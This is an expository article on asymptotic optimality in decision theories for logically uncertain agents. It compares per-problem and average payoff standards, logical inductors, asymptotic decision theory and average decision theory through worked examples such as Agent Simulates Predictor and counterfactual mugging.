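# Asymptotic optimality for decision theories under logical uncertainty: the limit of payoffs and the limit of average payoffs

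## Why bounded reasoners are judged in the limit, and by which limit

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it values and what it thinks likely. The standard Bayesian form assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows, including remote theorems of arithmetic, which no actual reasoner does. Since about 2016 a small group of researchers, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has worked on decision theories for agents that have not finished their computations. In these theories, an agent faces an endless list of decision problems, and its choices must become as good as those of the best available strategy as the list goes on. This requirement, called asymptotic optimality, allows the agent to choose less well along the way.

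Asymptotic optimality comes in two versions. One requires the payoff on each single problem to approach the optimum, as in asymptotic decision theory (AsDT), from late 2016. The other requires only that the running average of payoffs do so, as in average decision theory (AvDT), which Abram Demski proposed in 2017. The choice between them determines whether an agent may keep making mistakes forever, and whether it may lose on one problem to gain on another.

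### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer program that outputs the parity of the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi. Someone who has read the program but not run it does not know whether the digit is odd or even, but could work it out by thinking alone. The paper contrasts this with a coin toss that nobody saw, whose result no amount of thinking can reveal.

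Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because every statement implies a mathematical truth. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as any statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating anything.

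The same paper introduced the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. The definition treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone may buy or sell at the day's price. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at fifty cents forever, a trader who bought one share a day would be at a loss only until a proof appeared, and would then gain fifty cents a day forever. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits it. Such a strategy can be computed in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of the day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that computable logical inductors exist.

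One consequence is a theorem called provability induction. If a program can quickly list provable statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, however long their proofs are, then the probability the inductor gives to φₙ on day n tends to 1. For instance, suppose some very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. The claim that it does so on input n can be proved by running the program, but the run may last until long after day n. The inductor's probability for the nth claim on day n still tends to 1. If the price of φₙ on day n kept falling below 1 − ε, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and keep a profit of at least ε. It would never have more than a dollar at stake, and its profits would grow without bound. Similarly, the probabilities of a quickly listed sequence of refutable statements tend to 0. When quick methods can detect no pattern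 in which statements are true, as is presumably the case for claims about very remote digits of pi, the probabilities settle at the frequency of true statements, which is about 10 percent for the claim that such a digit is a 7.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. For any margin there is a day after which the probabilities stay within that margin of their target, but the theorems don't bound when that day comes, and no general computable bound can exist. Suppose a computable function took a provable statement and a margin, and returned a day after which the statement's probability stayed within that margin of 1. One could then test any statement for provability by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day past the bound on which the probability is too low. One of the searches would always end, because the probability of an unprovable statement converges to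 something below 1, so the procedure would decide provability, which no algorithm can do. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes the lack of any effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. A decision theory that takes its probabilities from a logical inductor therefore has no guarantee about early problems either.

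### Why a single decision is too little to go on

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two options. One pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and take the bet if it is a 1, but nobody can do this. If the digit is unpredictable for anyone with realistic computing power, the bet is worth 0.5 and the sensible choice is the 0.6. Yet the digit may well be a 1, in which case an agent that took the 0.6 did not choose the best option. That agent would fail a standard that requires optimality on every problem, because it did not know a digit it had no way to predict.

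Requiring the agent to do only as well as any fast program could on this problem is no weaker than requiring the optimal choice. One of the two programs "take the bet" and "take the 0.6" is optimal here, and both are fast because they compute nothing. The same is true of any finite list of problems, because a programmer could write the right answers into the code. A limit on computing time makes a difference only on an infinite list, because a program has finite length and must compute all but finitely many of the answers.

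Theorists therefore replace the single decision with an infinite sequence of decision problems, numbered by n, and assess strategies, which are rules that give an output for every problem in the sequence. The sequence may be a family of separate problems of growing difficulty, or n may stand for time, as it does in the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, where the agent learns from each reward before it meets the next problem. In their sequence version of the bet on pi, problem n offers a choice between the 2ⁿth binary digit and a known amount xₙ. Ideally, the agent would take the digit when xₙ is below 1/2 and the known amount when it is above. They argue that an agent that satisfies their criterion and cannot guess the digits better than chance follows this pattern "with limit frequency 1", meaning that the share of exceptions among the first n problems tends to zero.

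Optimality in the limit guarantees nothing about how an agent handles the first problem, or the millionth. An agent can be perfectly rational in this sense and still start out betting on the digits of pi at absurd odds. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory can tell us how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, so they settle for the more modest goal of learning to choose well in the limit.

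### Two standards, written out

Let uₙ(s) stand for the raw payoff of strategy s on problem n, which is what an agent that follows s receives on that problem alone. The average payoff up to problem n is

avgₙ(s) = (u₁(s) + u₂(s) + … + uₙ(s)) / n.

The agent being assessed, A, is also a strategy in this sense. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a later account of AsDT, defines an agent as a computable sequence of computable functions.

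A sequence of numbers has the limit L if, for every ε > 0, all but finitely many of its terms lie within ε of L. Many payoff sequences have no limit, but every bounded sequence has a lower limit and an upper limit. The lower limit, written lim inf, is the largest number a such that, for every ε > 0, all but finitely many terms are greater than a − ε. The upper limit, written lim sup, is the smallest number b such that, for every ε > 0, all but finitely many terms are less than b + ε. A bounded sequence has a limit exactly when the two are equal.

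Now fix a set of rival strategies. The raw standard is

lim inf (uₙ(A) − uₙ(B)) ≥ 0 for every rival B,

and the average standard is

lim inf (avgₙ(A) − avgₙ(B)) ≥ 0 for every rival B.

If all the limits exist, these reduce to the simpler conditions lim uₙ(A) ≥ lim uₙ(B) and lim avgₙ(A) ≥ lim avgₙ(B). If they do not, it matters that the subtraction comes before the limit. For example, if A receives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while B receives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, both sequences have lower limit 0 and upper limit 1, so comparing lower limits would rank the strategies equally. But their difference alternates between 1 and −1, so neither meets the raw standard against the other. Both averages tend to 1/2, so each strategy meets the average standard against the other.

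It also matters that both standards compare the agent with one rival at a time. Suppose that for every whole number k there is a rival that receives 1 on problems 1 to k and 0 from then on. After any number of problems some rival has a perfect average, yet each rival's average tends to 0. An agent that receives 1/2 every time trails the best average so far by 1/2 forever, and still meets both standards. This cannot happen with finitely many rivals. The gap has been known for decades in dynamic programming, the study of decisions in stages where each choice fixes the next state. Monderer and Sorin, in *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming*, define the lower long-run value of a starting state as the highest lower limit of average payoff that any single course of play can secure, and define the upper long-run value in the same way using the upper limit. They then construct a problem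 in which the best average over T stages tends to 1 as T grows, while no single course of play, nor any random mixture of them, has an expected average with a lower limit above 0. Their example is much harder to dismiss than the toy case, because the best T-stage averages converge uniformly over all starting states.

### What averaging forgives

If raw payoffs converge, their averages converge to the same value. Suppose the payoffs tend to L. Then for any ε > 0 there is an N such that every payoff after the Nth lies within ε of L. For n > N, the average of the first n payoffs differs from L by at most ε + C/n, where C is the total absolute deviation of the first N payoffs from L. C does not grow with n, so C/n tends to zero. The same reasoning applies to the differences uₙ(A) − uₙ(B), so any agent that meets the raw standard also meets the average standard against the same rivals.

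The converse fails, since the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average that tends to 1/2 but no raw limit. Now suppose the best strategy receives 1 on every problem, and an agent receives 1 except on problems whose numbers are perfect squares, where it receives 0. At most √n of the first n problems are squares, so the agent's average payoff is at least 1 − 1/√n, which tends to 1. The average is 0.9 after a hundred problems and 0.99 after ten thousand. The agent is therefore optimal on average, but its raw payoff falls to 0 infinitely often, so it is not optimal by the raw standard.

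The squares have density zero, meaning that their share of the first n problems tends to zero. The general pattern holds at least when payoffs are bounded and the agent never beats its rival on any single problem. The agent then meets the average standard if and only if, for every δ above zero, the problems on which it loses more than δ have density zero. The share of such problems is at most the average loss divided by δ, so it tends to zero if the average loss does. Conversely, the average loss is at most δ plus the largest possible loss times that share.

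Both provisos matter. If an agent loses k on problem k² for every positive integer k, its mistakes get larger as they get rarer. After k² problems its total loss is k(k + 1)/2, so its average loss tends to 1/2 even though the mistakes have density zero. If the agent sometimes beats its rival, its gains can offset its losses. Against a rival that always receives 1/2, an agent whose payoffs alternate between 1 and 0 does worse on half of all problems but still meets the average standard. Theorists of learning agents make a similar distinction between strong and weak asymptotic optimality.

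One reason to accept the laxer standard is that an agent that has to learn may be unable to meet the stricter one. In a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent can have 1/2 for certain, or it can take an offer that pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, declines it, and 0 otherwise. Any agent that takes the offer therefore gets 0. Suppose an agent faces this problem repeatedly, and one of the hypotheses it considers is "take the offer, it will pay 1". Under their criterion, an agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent itself expects only if it keeps testing the hypothesis, so that the total by which rewards fall short of promises grows without bound. Each test here adds 1 to that total, so the agent must take the offer infinitely often. It cannot meet the raw standard, because its payoff keeps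 dropping to 0 where the strategy "always take the sure half" receives 1/2. It can meet the average standard by spacing the tests ever further apart.

Averages can also fail to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements grouped into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in a cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether a digit of pi too remote to compute in practice is even. Each cluster is about nine times as long as everything before it, so more than nine tenths of the statements so far are true after every true cluster, and fewer than one tenth are true after every false one. If even and odd digits both keep turning up, the running average of the truth values has no limit, because its lower limit is at most 0.1 and its upper limit is at least 0.9.

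Such lists cause trouble for the average standard. Suppose an agent chooses on each problem between betting "true", betting "false" and taking a sure 1/2, with a payoff of 1 for a correct bet. An agent that cannot foresee the digits can hardly do better than the sure half, but at the end of every cluster either "always bet true" or "always bet false" has an average above 0.9. The agent's average regret, its loss per problem compared with a stated rival, therefore rises back above 0.4 infinitely often. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) showed more generally that when forecasters learn the outcomes of their predictions only after unbounded delays, even optimal forecasters might not have average regret that tends to zero. They instead assessed forecasters on sparse subsequences of independent predictions, and showed that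 a forecaster can still converge to the Bayes-optimal predictions on those.

If a strategy's payoffs converge to L, so do its payoffs on any infinite subsequence of the problems, but the limit of its average payoffs can differ between subsequences. For example, the payoffs 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a limiting average of 1/2 over all the problems, 1 over the odd-numbered ones and 0 over the even-numbered ones.

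### Actions, payoffs and expected payoffs

"The agent converges" can mean that its actions, its payoffs, or the payoffs it expects settle down. None of these guarantees the others. An agent that always bets on the next remote digit of pi never changes its action, but its payoffs jump between 0 and 1. An agent that alternates between two options that both pay 1 has constant payoffs but never settles on an action.

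Expected payoffs are available because a logical inductor also gives expected values for quantities that nobody has computed yet. The expected payoff of betting on the digit tends to 1/2, since the inductor's probability for the digit does. Suppose the alternative is a sure 0.4. Betting is clearly the better policy, but it does worse by 0.4 whenever the digit is 0, which happens infinitely often. It therefore fails against the worse policy when judged by the limit of raw payoffs, even though its expected payoff is higher by 0.1 in the limit. AsDT avoids this problem by picking the strategy with the highest expected payoff on the present problem. Expected payoffs are less necessary for a standard based on averages, because the actual payoffs from the digits also average 1/2.

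Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, on a quickly listed sequence of decidable statements, the gap between a logical inductor's average probability and the actual frequency of truth comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and that if the gap converges, it converges to 0. So for bets on such statements, average expected payoff and average actual payoff agree in the limit whenever the frequency of truth converges. On the clusters, the frequency does not converge. If the digits are hard to predict, the inductor's probability for each new statement tends to 1/2, and so does the expected payoff of betting "true". Neither the actual payoffs of that bet nor their averages converge.

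In AsDT and AvDT, ε is a setting of the agent that the designer fixes, whereas in the definition of a limit it is a margin that can be made as small as one likes. The guarantee therefore weakens to lim inf (avgₙ(A) − avgₙ(B)) ≥ −ε, or the corresponding formula for raw payoffs, and an agent with ε = 0.01 may fall short by a hundredth on every problem forever. The agent needs this tolerance because estimates at any finite stage are rough. Two strategies with the same limit may trade places in the estimates forever, and an agent that ignores leads smaller than ε will not switch back and forth with them. Since shrinking ε produces a different agent, a proof that covers every positive ε, with one agent for each, does not by itself provide a single agent whose shortfall tends to zero.

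### Payoffs for actions not taken

Both standards use the payoff the agent receives on problem n, uₙ(A), and a counterfactual payoff that nobody observes, uₙ(B), which is what the agent would have received had it acted as B does. In bandit problems, where a gambler picks among slot machines with unknown odds, the problem description itself includes the payoffs of the machines the gambler doesn't play.

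The problem is harder for an agent that can compute its own action. Suppose it receives 5 if it outputs 5, and 10 if it outputs 10. If it can prove that it will output 5, then in ordinary logic every sentence beginning "if I output 10" is true, including "if I output 10, I receive nothing", because the condition is false. Using probabilities instead of proofs does not solve the problem. In a 2017 post, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant gave this choice to an agent that consults a logical inductor, and found that the agent cannot be guaranteed to eventually take the 10. As long as the agent keeps taking the 5, a trader who thinks the inductor undervalues the 10 cannot profit from betting on it, so the estimate is not corrected.

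In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, it is unclear even in principle what the agent would have received from the option it declined. If the agent takes the guaranteed 1/2, the offer might have paid 1, because the agent's program did decline it, or 0, because a program that took the offer would not have been declining it. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore leave counterfactual rewards undefined, and compare the reward a hypothesis promised with the reward the agent received when it followed that hypothesis. AsDT and AvDT cannot leave these rewards undefined, because both rank strategies that the agent is not following and so need a way to assign a value to uₙ(B).

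## Judging each decision by its own payoff: asymptotic decision theory

AsDT gives uₙ(B) a value by putting strategy B into a model of the decision problem. The agent then follows the strategy it expects to have the highest payoff on the current problem, without considering payoffs on other problems.

The argument for leaving out the payoffs from other problems is that the present choice cannot change them. If the problems do not affect each other, an agent facing problem 10,000 can gain or lose only on that problem. An agent that errs only on perfect squares will err on problem 10,000, yet the average standard allows this. The raw standard rules that agent out, but it would still allow an agent that errs only on problem 10,000.

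A record of past payoffs may also leave out something the agent knows. Suppose "output 0" would have earned a payoff on nine tenths of the earlier problems, but the agent can calculate that the present problem gives a payoff only for outputting 1. The expected payoff on this problem reflects that calculation, but the average payoff of "output 0" does not. Rearranging an infinite list of problems can also change the limit of a strategy's average payoff, though it never changes the limit of the raw payoffs. If the payoffs are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, listing two of the 1s for every 0 raises the limiting average from 1/2 to 2/3. It is hard to see why the merit of a choice should depend on the order of the other problems.

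### The 2016 paper and the 2018 write-up

An account named gallabytes posted "Asymptotic Decision Theory", with a link to gallabytes.com, on 15 October 2016, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2016), a site that mirrors the LessWrong forum. The paper's author is not named in the listing and remains unconfirmed. This description of the theory therefore relies on *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, from September 2018, and on the comments beneath it, where one participant recalls having helped to invent the theory. According to LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, a forum user called Diffractor wrote the 2018 write-up.

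Most of these posts abbreviate the theory to ADT. The longer abbreviation, AsDT, comes from *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, which uses it to distinguish the theory from average decision theory, the subject of that post.

### Choosing with a known embedder

AsDT consists of two algorithms, which *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* calls SADT and DDT. SADT chooses a strategy when the designer has supplied a model of the problem, and DDT learns which model to use.

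SADT uses a finite list of strategies. Each strategy takes the number n and the logical inductor's prices on day n, and returns an action. It must be computable so that the agent can copy its action. Two examples are "always take action 1" and "take action 1 if the inductor gives this statement a probability above one half".

The model of the problem is an embedder, E. For each n it supplies a function Eₙ that takes an action and returns a payoff between 0 and 1. The function may use random bits, as a simulated coin toss would, provided that a program can approximate the odds of each payoff. Write Eₙ(s) for the payoff when strategy s supplies the action, and 𝔼ₙ[X] for the inductor's expected value of X on day n. SADT finds the strategy s on its list with the highest value of

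𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(s)]

and takes the action that s takes. The agent does not have to run the embedder, which may contain a simulation far too long to finish in time. It needs only the inductor's estimate of the result.

A known embedder removes the difficulty that *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* found in the choice between 5 and 10. The payoff for taking the 10 is then the output of a function, so a trader who bets on it collects when the calculation finishes, even if the agent keeps taking the 5. The inductor's estimates for both actions therefore become accurate without the agent needing to explore.

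### Learning the embedder

DDT starts from a finite list of embedders and has to find out which of them fit the actual problem. Let Uₙ be the payoff the agent receives on problem n. The 2018 version assumes fast feedback, meaning that by day n + 1 the inductor learns an interval that contains Uₙ. It uses an interval because the exact payoff might have infinitely many digits.

DDT checks each embedder by putting the agent itself into it. This is possible because a program can contain a description of its own code. If A is the whole AsDT agent, an embedder passes the check on problem n when

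|𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(A)] − 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ]| < δₙ,

so the embedder must give the agent about the payoff that the inductor expects it to receive in reality. The original agent had a fixed tolerance ε, and the 2018 version replaces it with a sequence δₙ that shrinks to zero. The check is also gradual, because DDT multiplies each embedder's estimate by a factor that falls to 0 as the gap approaches δₙ.

Next, DDT works out the payoff SADT would get under each embedder that passes, and picks the embedder with the highest payoff. The agent then takes the action that SADT recommends for that embedder. This choice is optimistic because the agent acts on the model with the highest payoff among those that seem to fit reality.

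To see why optimism helps, suppose the agent chooses between 5 and 10 dollars and has three embedders on its list. The true one gives a payoff equal to the agent's output. A pessimistic one gives the correct payoff for outputting 5 but gives 0 for outputting 10. An overoptimistic one gives the correct payoff for outputting 10 but gives 20 for outputting 5. While the agent keeps outputting 5, the pessimistic embedder passes the check because its payoff for 5 matches what the agent receives. The true embedder also passes and gives a payoff of 10 for outputting 10, so the agent switches to 10. If the agent instead acts on the overoptimistic embedder, it outputs 5 and receives 5 rather than 20, so that embedder fails the check.

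All this depends on the true embedder passing. Diffractor's write-up proves that if the real payoffs come from putting the agent into E with fresh random bits, then 𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(A)] and 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ] converge to each other. The proof adapts a trading strategy from Garrabrant and colleagues. Suppose the first estimate exceeded the second by a fixed amount on infinitely many problems. A trader could sell small fractions of a share in the first quantity and buy equal fractions in the second, until one whole share had changed hands. Both quantities have the same probability distribution, so over enough problems the random differences between them nearly cancel and the trader keeps most of the difference in price. By repeating this, the trader would exploit the inductor, which is impossible. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a designer who shrinks δₙ too quickly could make the agent reject the true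 embedder.

The check is weak because it tests an embedder only on what the agent is expected to do. Once the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the agent outputting 10, the rosy embedder passes again, and the agent goes back to outputting 5 because that embedder predicts a payoff of 20 for it. This cannot happen often, because if the inductor gives 5 a probability of p, the rosy embedder overestimates the agent's payoff by 15p, which fails a tight check unless p is tiny. But an agent that outputs 5 infinitely often fails the raw standard, even if it meets the average one.

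Diffractor measures success by average payoffs. In the write-up, an agent dominates a strategy on an embedder if its regret relative to that strategy is sublinear, meaning that any average shortfall vanishes in the limit. The 2018 version of AsDT thus chooses by the expected payoff on the present problem, but Diffractor assesses it by the average of actual payoffs.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* also criticizes the check, based on a game of chicken between two AsDT agents. The post proposes giving the embedder the recommended strategy instead of the agent. In the example above, this would permanently exclude the rosy embedder, since it gives 20 to "always output 5" while the agent is receiving 10. But it would also exclude the true embedder whenever the agent is outputting 5, because that embedder gives 10 to "always output 10" while the agent is receiving 5. The gloomy embedder would pass,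 and the agent would keep outputting 5. This supports the post's suspicion that the new check might turn AsDT into something like logical inductor decision theory (LIDT), in which an agent uses its own history to predict what would happen if it took each action itself.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

AsDT's main success is on Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem that goes back to an early LessWrong post by the user cousin_it. In the original problem, a predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box that holds 1,000 dollars. The closed box contains a million dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Usually the predictor knows the agent better than the agent knows the predictor. In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did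 before making its own choice.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* turns this into a formula. Action 1 corresponds to taking the closed box alone, and action 2 to taking both. On problem n, the agent receives 1,000 dollars if it picks action 2, plus 1,000,000 dollars times the inductor's probability, on day n, that the agent will pick action 1. The inductor thus plays the part of the predictor. The agent can read the day's prices before it acts, so it knows how much of the million it will get. The extreme cases are these:

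| | Predictor is sure of action 1 | Predictor is sure of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes action 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes action 2 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Action 2 pays 1,000 dollars more in both columns and at every probability in between, so an agent that treats the probability as fixed will take action 2 on every problem. The inductor will learn to predict this, and the agent will end up with 1,000 dollars each time. LIDT agents that explore also end up with 1,000 dollars, because the predictor cannot foresee their rare exploratory actions.

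SADT gets a different answer because it compares whole strategies. Its embedder puts a strategy in both places where the agent appears in the problem, so the strategy both picks the action and is the target of the prediction. The strategy "always take action 1" trivially provably outputs 1 on problem n, so by provability induction the inductor's probability of action 1 tends to 1 and the payoff tends to 1,000,000 dollars. For "always take action 2", the probability of action 1 tends to 0 and the payoff tends to 1,000 dollars. SADT therefore copies the first strategy, and as the inductor learns that SADT always takes action 1, SADT's own payoff also approaches 1,000,000 dollars.

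Whether this agent does best on each problem depends on the embedder, which determines what uₙ(B) means. According to *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, an LIDT agent would see that it gets more money "on this particular instance" by taking both boxes. If uₙ(B) is what the agent would receive if its action changed and the prediction stayed the same, the agent that takes action 1 gets 1,000 dollars less than its rival on every problem and fails the raw standard. If uₙ(B) is what the agent would receive if B had been there all along for the predictor to predict, the same agent is optimal. The raw standard was attractive because it appeals to the payoff on this very problem, but that appeal is compatible with both readings.

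This matters in practice when the agent has to learn the embedder. Diffractor claims only that AsDT converges on action 1 if it learns to use the true embedder. Suppose its list also contains an embedder that holds the prediction fixed at p, the inductor's actual probability that the AsDT agent will take action 1. Both embedders pass the check, because both give the agent's actual expected payoff when the agent itself is put in. Under the true embedder, action 1 yields 1,000,000 dollars. Under the other, action 2 yields 1,000 + 1,000,000p dollars, which is more when p is above 0.999 and less when p is below it. If p approached 1, the agent would switch to action 2, and if p then approached 0, the agent would switch back. So p can settle only near 0.999, where the two payoffs are equal.

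With these figures the agent still averages about 999,001 dollars. But if action 2 paid a bonus of 500,000 dollars, the same reasoning would give p = 1/2 and an average of 750,000 dollars, which is 250,000 less than "always take action 1" would earn. So AsDT's success on this problem depends on what else is on its list.

Diffractor is 90 percent confident that AsDT will do well on two related problems, Parfit's Hitchhiker and XOR Blackmail. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. In XOR Blackmail, a reliable predictor sends a demand for money if either a disaster has already struck or the recipient will pay, but not both. In both problems, putting a whole strategy into the problem also changes what the predictor does. AsDT doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks agents who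 lose a coin toss for money, and rewards agents who win it if they would have paid after losing.

### The conditions of the original guarantee

The 2016 paper claimed an optimality theorem only for problems that met several conditions, one of which was that the embedders be continuous. Roughly, if two strategies came to choose almost the same thing, an embedder had to give them almost the same payoff. According to a more exact version in the comments on the 2018 write-up, for every ε there must be a δ such that, if the inductor expects the outputs of two strategies to differ by less than δ, it expects their payoffs to differ by less than ε.

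Continuity is a fairness requirement. It lets payoffs depend on what an agent does but not on how the agent chose to do it. SADT needs this requirement because it gets its payoffs by copying the actions of other programs. If a predictor rewarded a program for being that program, SADT could copy all its actions and still not get the reward.

The other conditions required every strategy on the list to converge to a single probability distribution over actions, and every embedder to converge to a single payoff when given such a strategy. This made it possible to rank strategies by their limiting payoffs. With a finite list, the strategies with the highest limiting payoff eventually beat all the others by some fixed margin, and an agent that can detect this margin will stop using the others. If payoffs kept fluctuating, the best strategy could keep changing forever. The paper also replaced the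 plain maximum with a continuous version that mixes strategies whose estimates are close. Even with all these conditions, its proof contains an error, which Diffractor found in the step from equal payoffs to equal behaviour.

Very few problems meet the conditions. Diffractor's write-up gives "predict this sequence of bits" as a task that fails them. Suppose problem n gives a payoff of 1 for outputting the nth term of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The strategy "always output 0" has a limit, but its payoffs alternate between 1 and 0, so the embedder violates the condition on payoffs. The best strategy, outputting the sequence itself, cannot be on the list because its actions never converge.

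In this case the designer could get around the conditions by renaming the actions. If the agent chooses between "follow the alternating pattern" and "do the opposite", the two constant strategies always receive 1 and 0, and everything converges. But the designer would have to know the pattern already, and the task was to predict it.

The 2018 version drops the conditions on convergence and continuity and uses an ordinary maximum. In the original, a strategy could output a probability distribution over actions. Diffractor thought this assumed too much, since an agent may have no perfect source of randomness. In the new version, each strategy returns one definite action, which may be to consult a random number generator in the environment. An embedder can represent correlations between that generator and other things in the problem.

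With these changes, the algorithm can handle bit prediction and many other problems, but it has no optimality theorem. Diffractor proposed a conjecture about regret instead, then reported in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* that the game of chicken is a counterexample.

### Why the list of embedders is finite

Both versions use a finite list of embedders because of optimism. Diffractor illustrates this with a button and an infinite list of embedders. In the first, pressing the button always gives a payoff of 1. In the second, the first press gives an electric shock and every later press gives a payoff of 1. The third has two shocks first, the fourth has three, and so on. There is also the true embedder, in which every press gives a shock.

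An optimistic agent presses the button and receives a shock. This contradicts the first embedder, but the second predicted the shock and predicts a payment for the next press, so the agent presses again. After any number of shocks, some embedder fits them all and still predicts that the next press will pay, so the agent keeps pressing. Its payoff never improves, so it fails both standards against the strategy "never press". If the list had only a thousand such embedders, a thousand presses would contradict them all.

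A finite list may not include the correct embedder. If it doesn't, there is no guarantee that any embedder on the list passes the check, or that one that passes is correct about the actions the agent does not take.

A commenter replied that methods for bandit problems with infinitely many machines should work here if the agent penalised more complex embedders. A simple calculation supports the idea. An embedder that predicts k shocks must specify k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. If the agent deducts 0.1 for each digit, the deduction equals the promised payoff of 1 by k = 1,024. If not pressing yields 0, the agent stops pressing after about a thousand shocks. However, the same penalty would make it give up on a button that really would start yielding 1 after two thousand shocks. If the penalty faded with time, the agent would eventually try that button again, but it would also return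 to a button that only gives shocks. The commenter did not work out a penalty or prove that one would make AsDT optimal.

Even with the right embedder, AsDT treats each choice separately. Diffractor lists this as one of AsDT's defects, because in a general environment one choice may affect the next. Suppose that on problem 1 the agent can give up 0.1 of its payoff for a tool that adds 0.1 to its payoff on every later problem. The embedder for problem 1 returns only the payoff on problem 1, which the tool lowers, so the agent does not take it. The argument for counting only the present payoff does not apply here, because it assumed that the present choice could not change the other payoffs.

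## Judging strategies by their average payoff: average decision theory

On each problem, an AvDT agent follows whichever strategy would have had the highest average payoff over the problems so far, rather than considering only the present payoff, as AsDT does. Demski proposed this in May 2017, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, in response to two obstacles that Garrabrant had described for agents that rely on a logical inductor. The first is the problem with untaken actions that arises in the choice between 5 and 10. The second is that nobody had a satisfactory account of how an agent could be updateless about a mathematical fact it has worked out for itself. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned some fact, and keeps to it afterwards.

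Demski asked whether solving the first problem would also solve the second. He supposed that we had an axiomatic system, called LC, whose theorems state what an agent would have received had it followed another strategy. He would trust these theorems at least as much as his own intuitions. If LC implies that taking the 10 would have been worse, then it would have been worse. This gives uₙ(B) a value by assumption, so the only remaining question is how the agent should use these values.

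### Paying for a digit of pi

Correct counterfactuals alone do not make an agent updateless. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (10,000 − 100)/2 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses money. The argument for paying is that the agent would have accepted this wager before the toss, and would have bound its later self to pay if it could.

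*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a 2009 forum post, replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the 100 dollars and explains that, had the digit been odd, Omega would have given 10,000 dollars to an agent willing to pay when it is even. Demski concedes that correct counterfactuals don't help here. Paying cannot make the digit odd, so its only true consequence is the loss of 100 dollars.

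When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it were even. In the 2009 post, Omega replaces the calculation of the digit's parity in the agent's program with the answer "even" and runs the edited program. Without this edit, an agent could be willing to pay only when the digit is odd, and so collect 10,000 dollars each time it is odd without ever paying. The edited version of that agent refuses to pay, so the agent receives nothing.

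Such an edit may not always make sense. One commenter asked how Omega would compute what an agent would do if 0 were odd, and concluded that the answer must depend on arbitrary details of Omega's own program. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* raises a similar objection. An agent that checks an odd digit will find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that the digit was even. This objection does not apply if Omega only tests what the agent would do on being told that the digit is even, because running a program on a given input has a definite result. All these tests give the same answer for a strategy that pays whatever the digit is, and Demski's calculation uses only simple strategies of this kind.

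### The average over many digits

Demski considers a sequence of such problems instead of a single one. Let problem n use the nth decimal digit of pi. The strategy "always pay" receives −100 if the digit is even and 10,000 if it is odd, while "always refuse" receives 0 every time. If both parities keep turning up, the raw payoffs of "always pay" jump between −100 and 10,000 forever and have no limit. Its average depends only on oₙ, the share of odd digits among the first n:

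avgₙ(always pay) = 10,000 · oₙ − 100 · (1 − oₙ) = 10,100 · oₙ − 100.

Seven of the first ten decimals (1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5) are odd, so the average after ten problems is 6,970 dollars. Of the first hundred decimals, 49 are odd, so the average is 4,849 dollars. If oₙ tends to 1/2, the average tends to 4,950, the value of the original wager before the toss.

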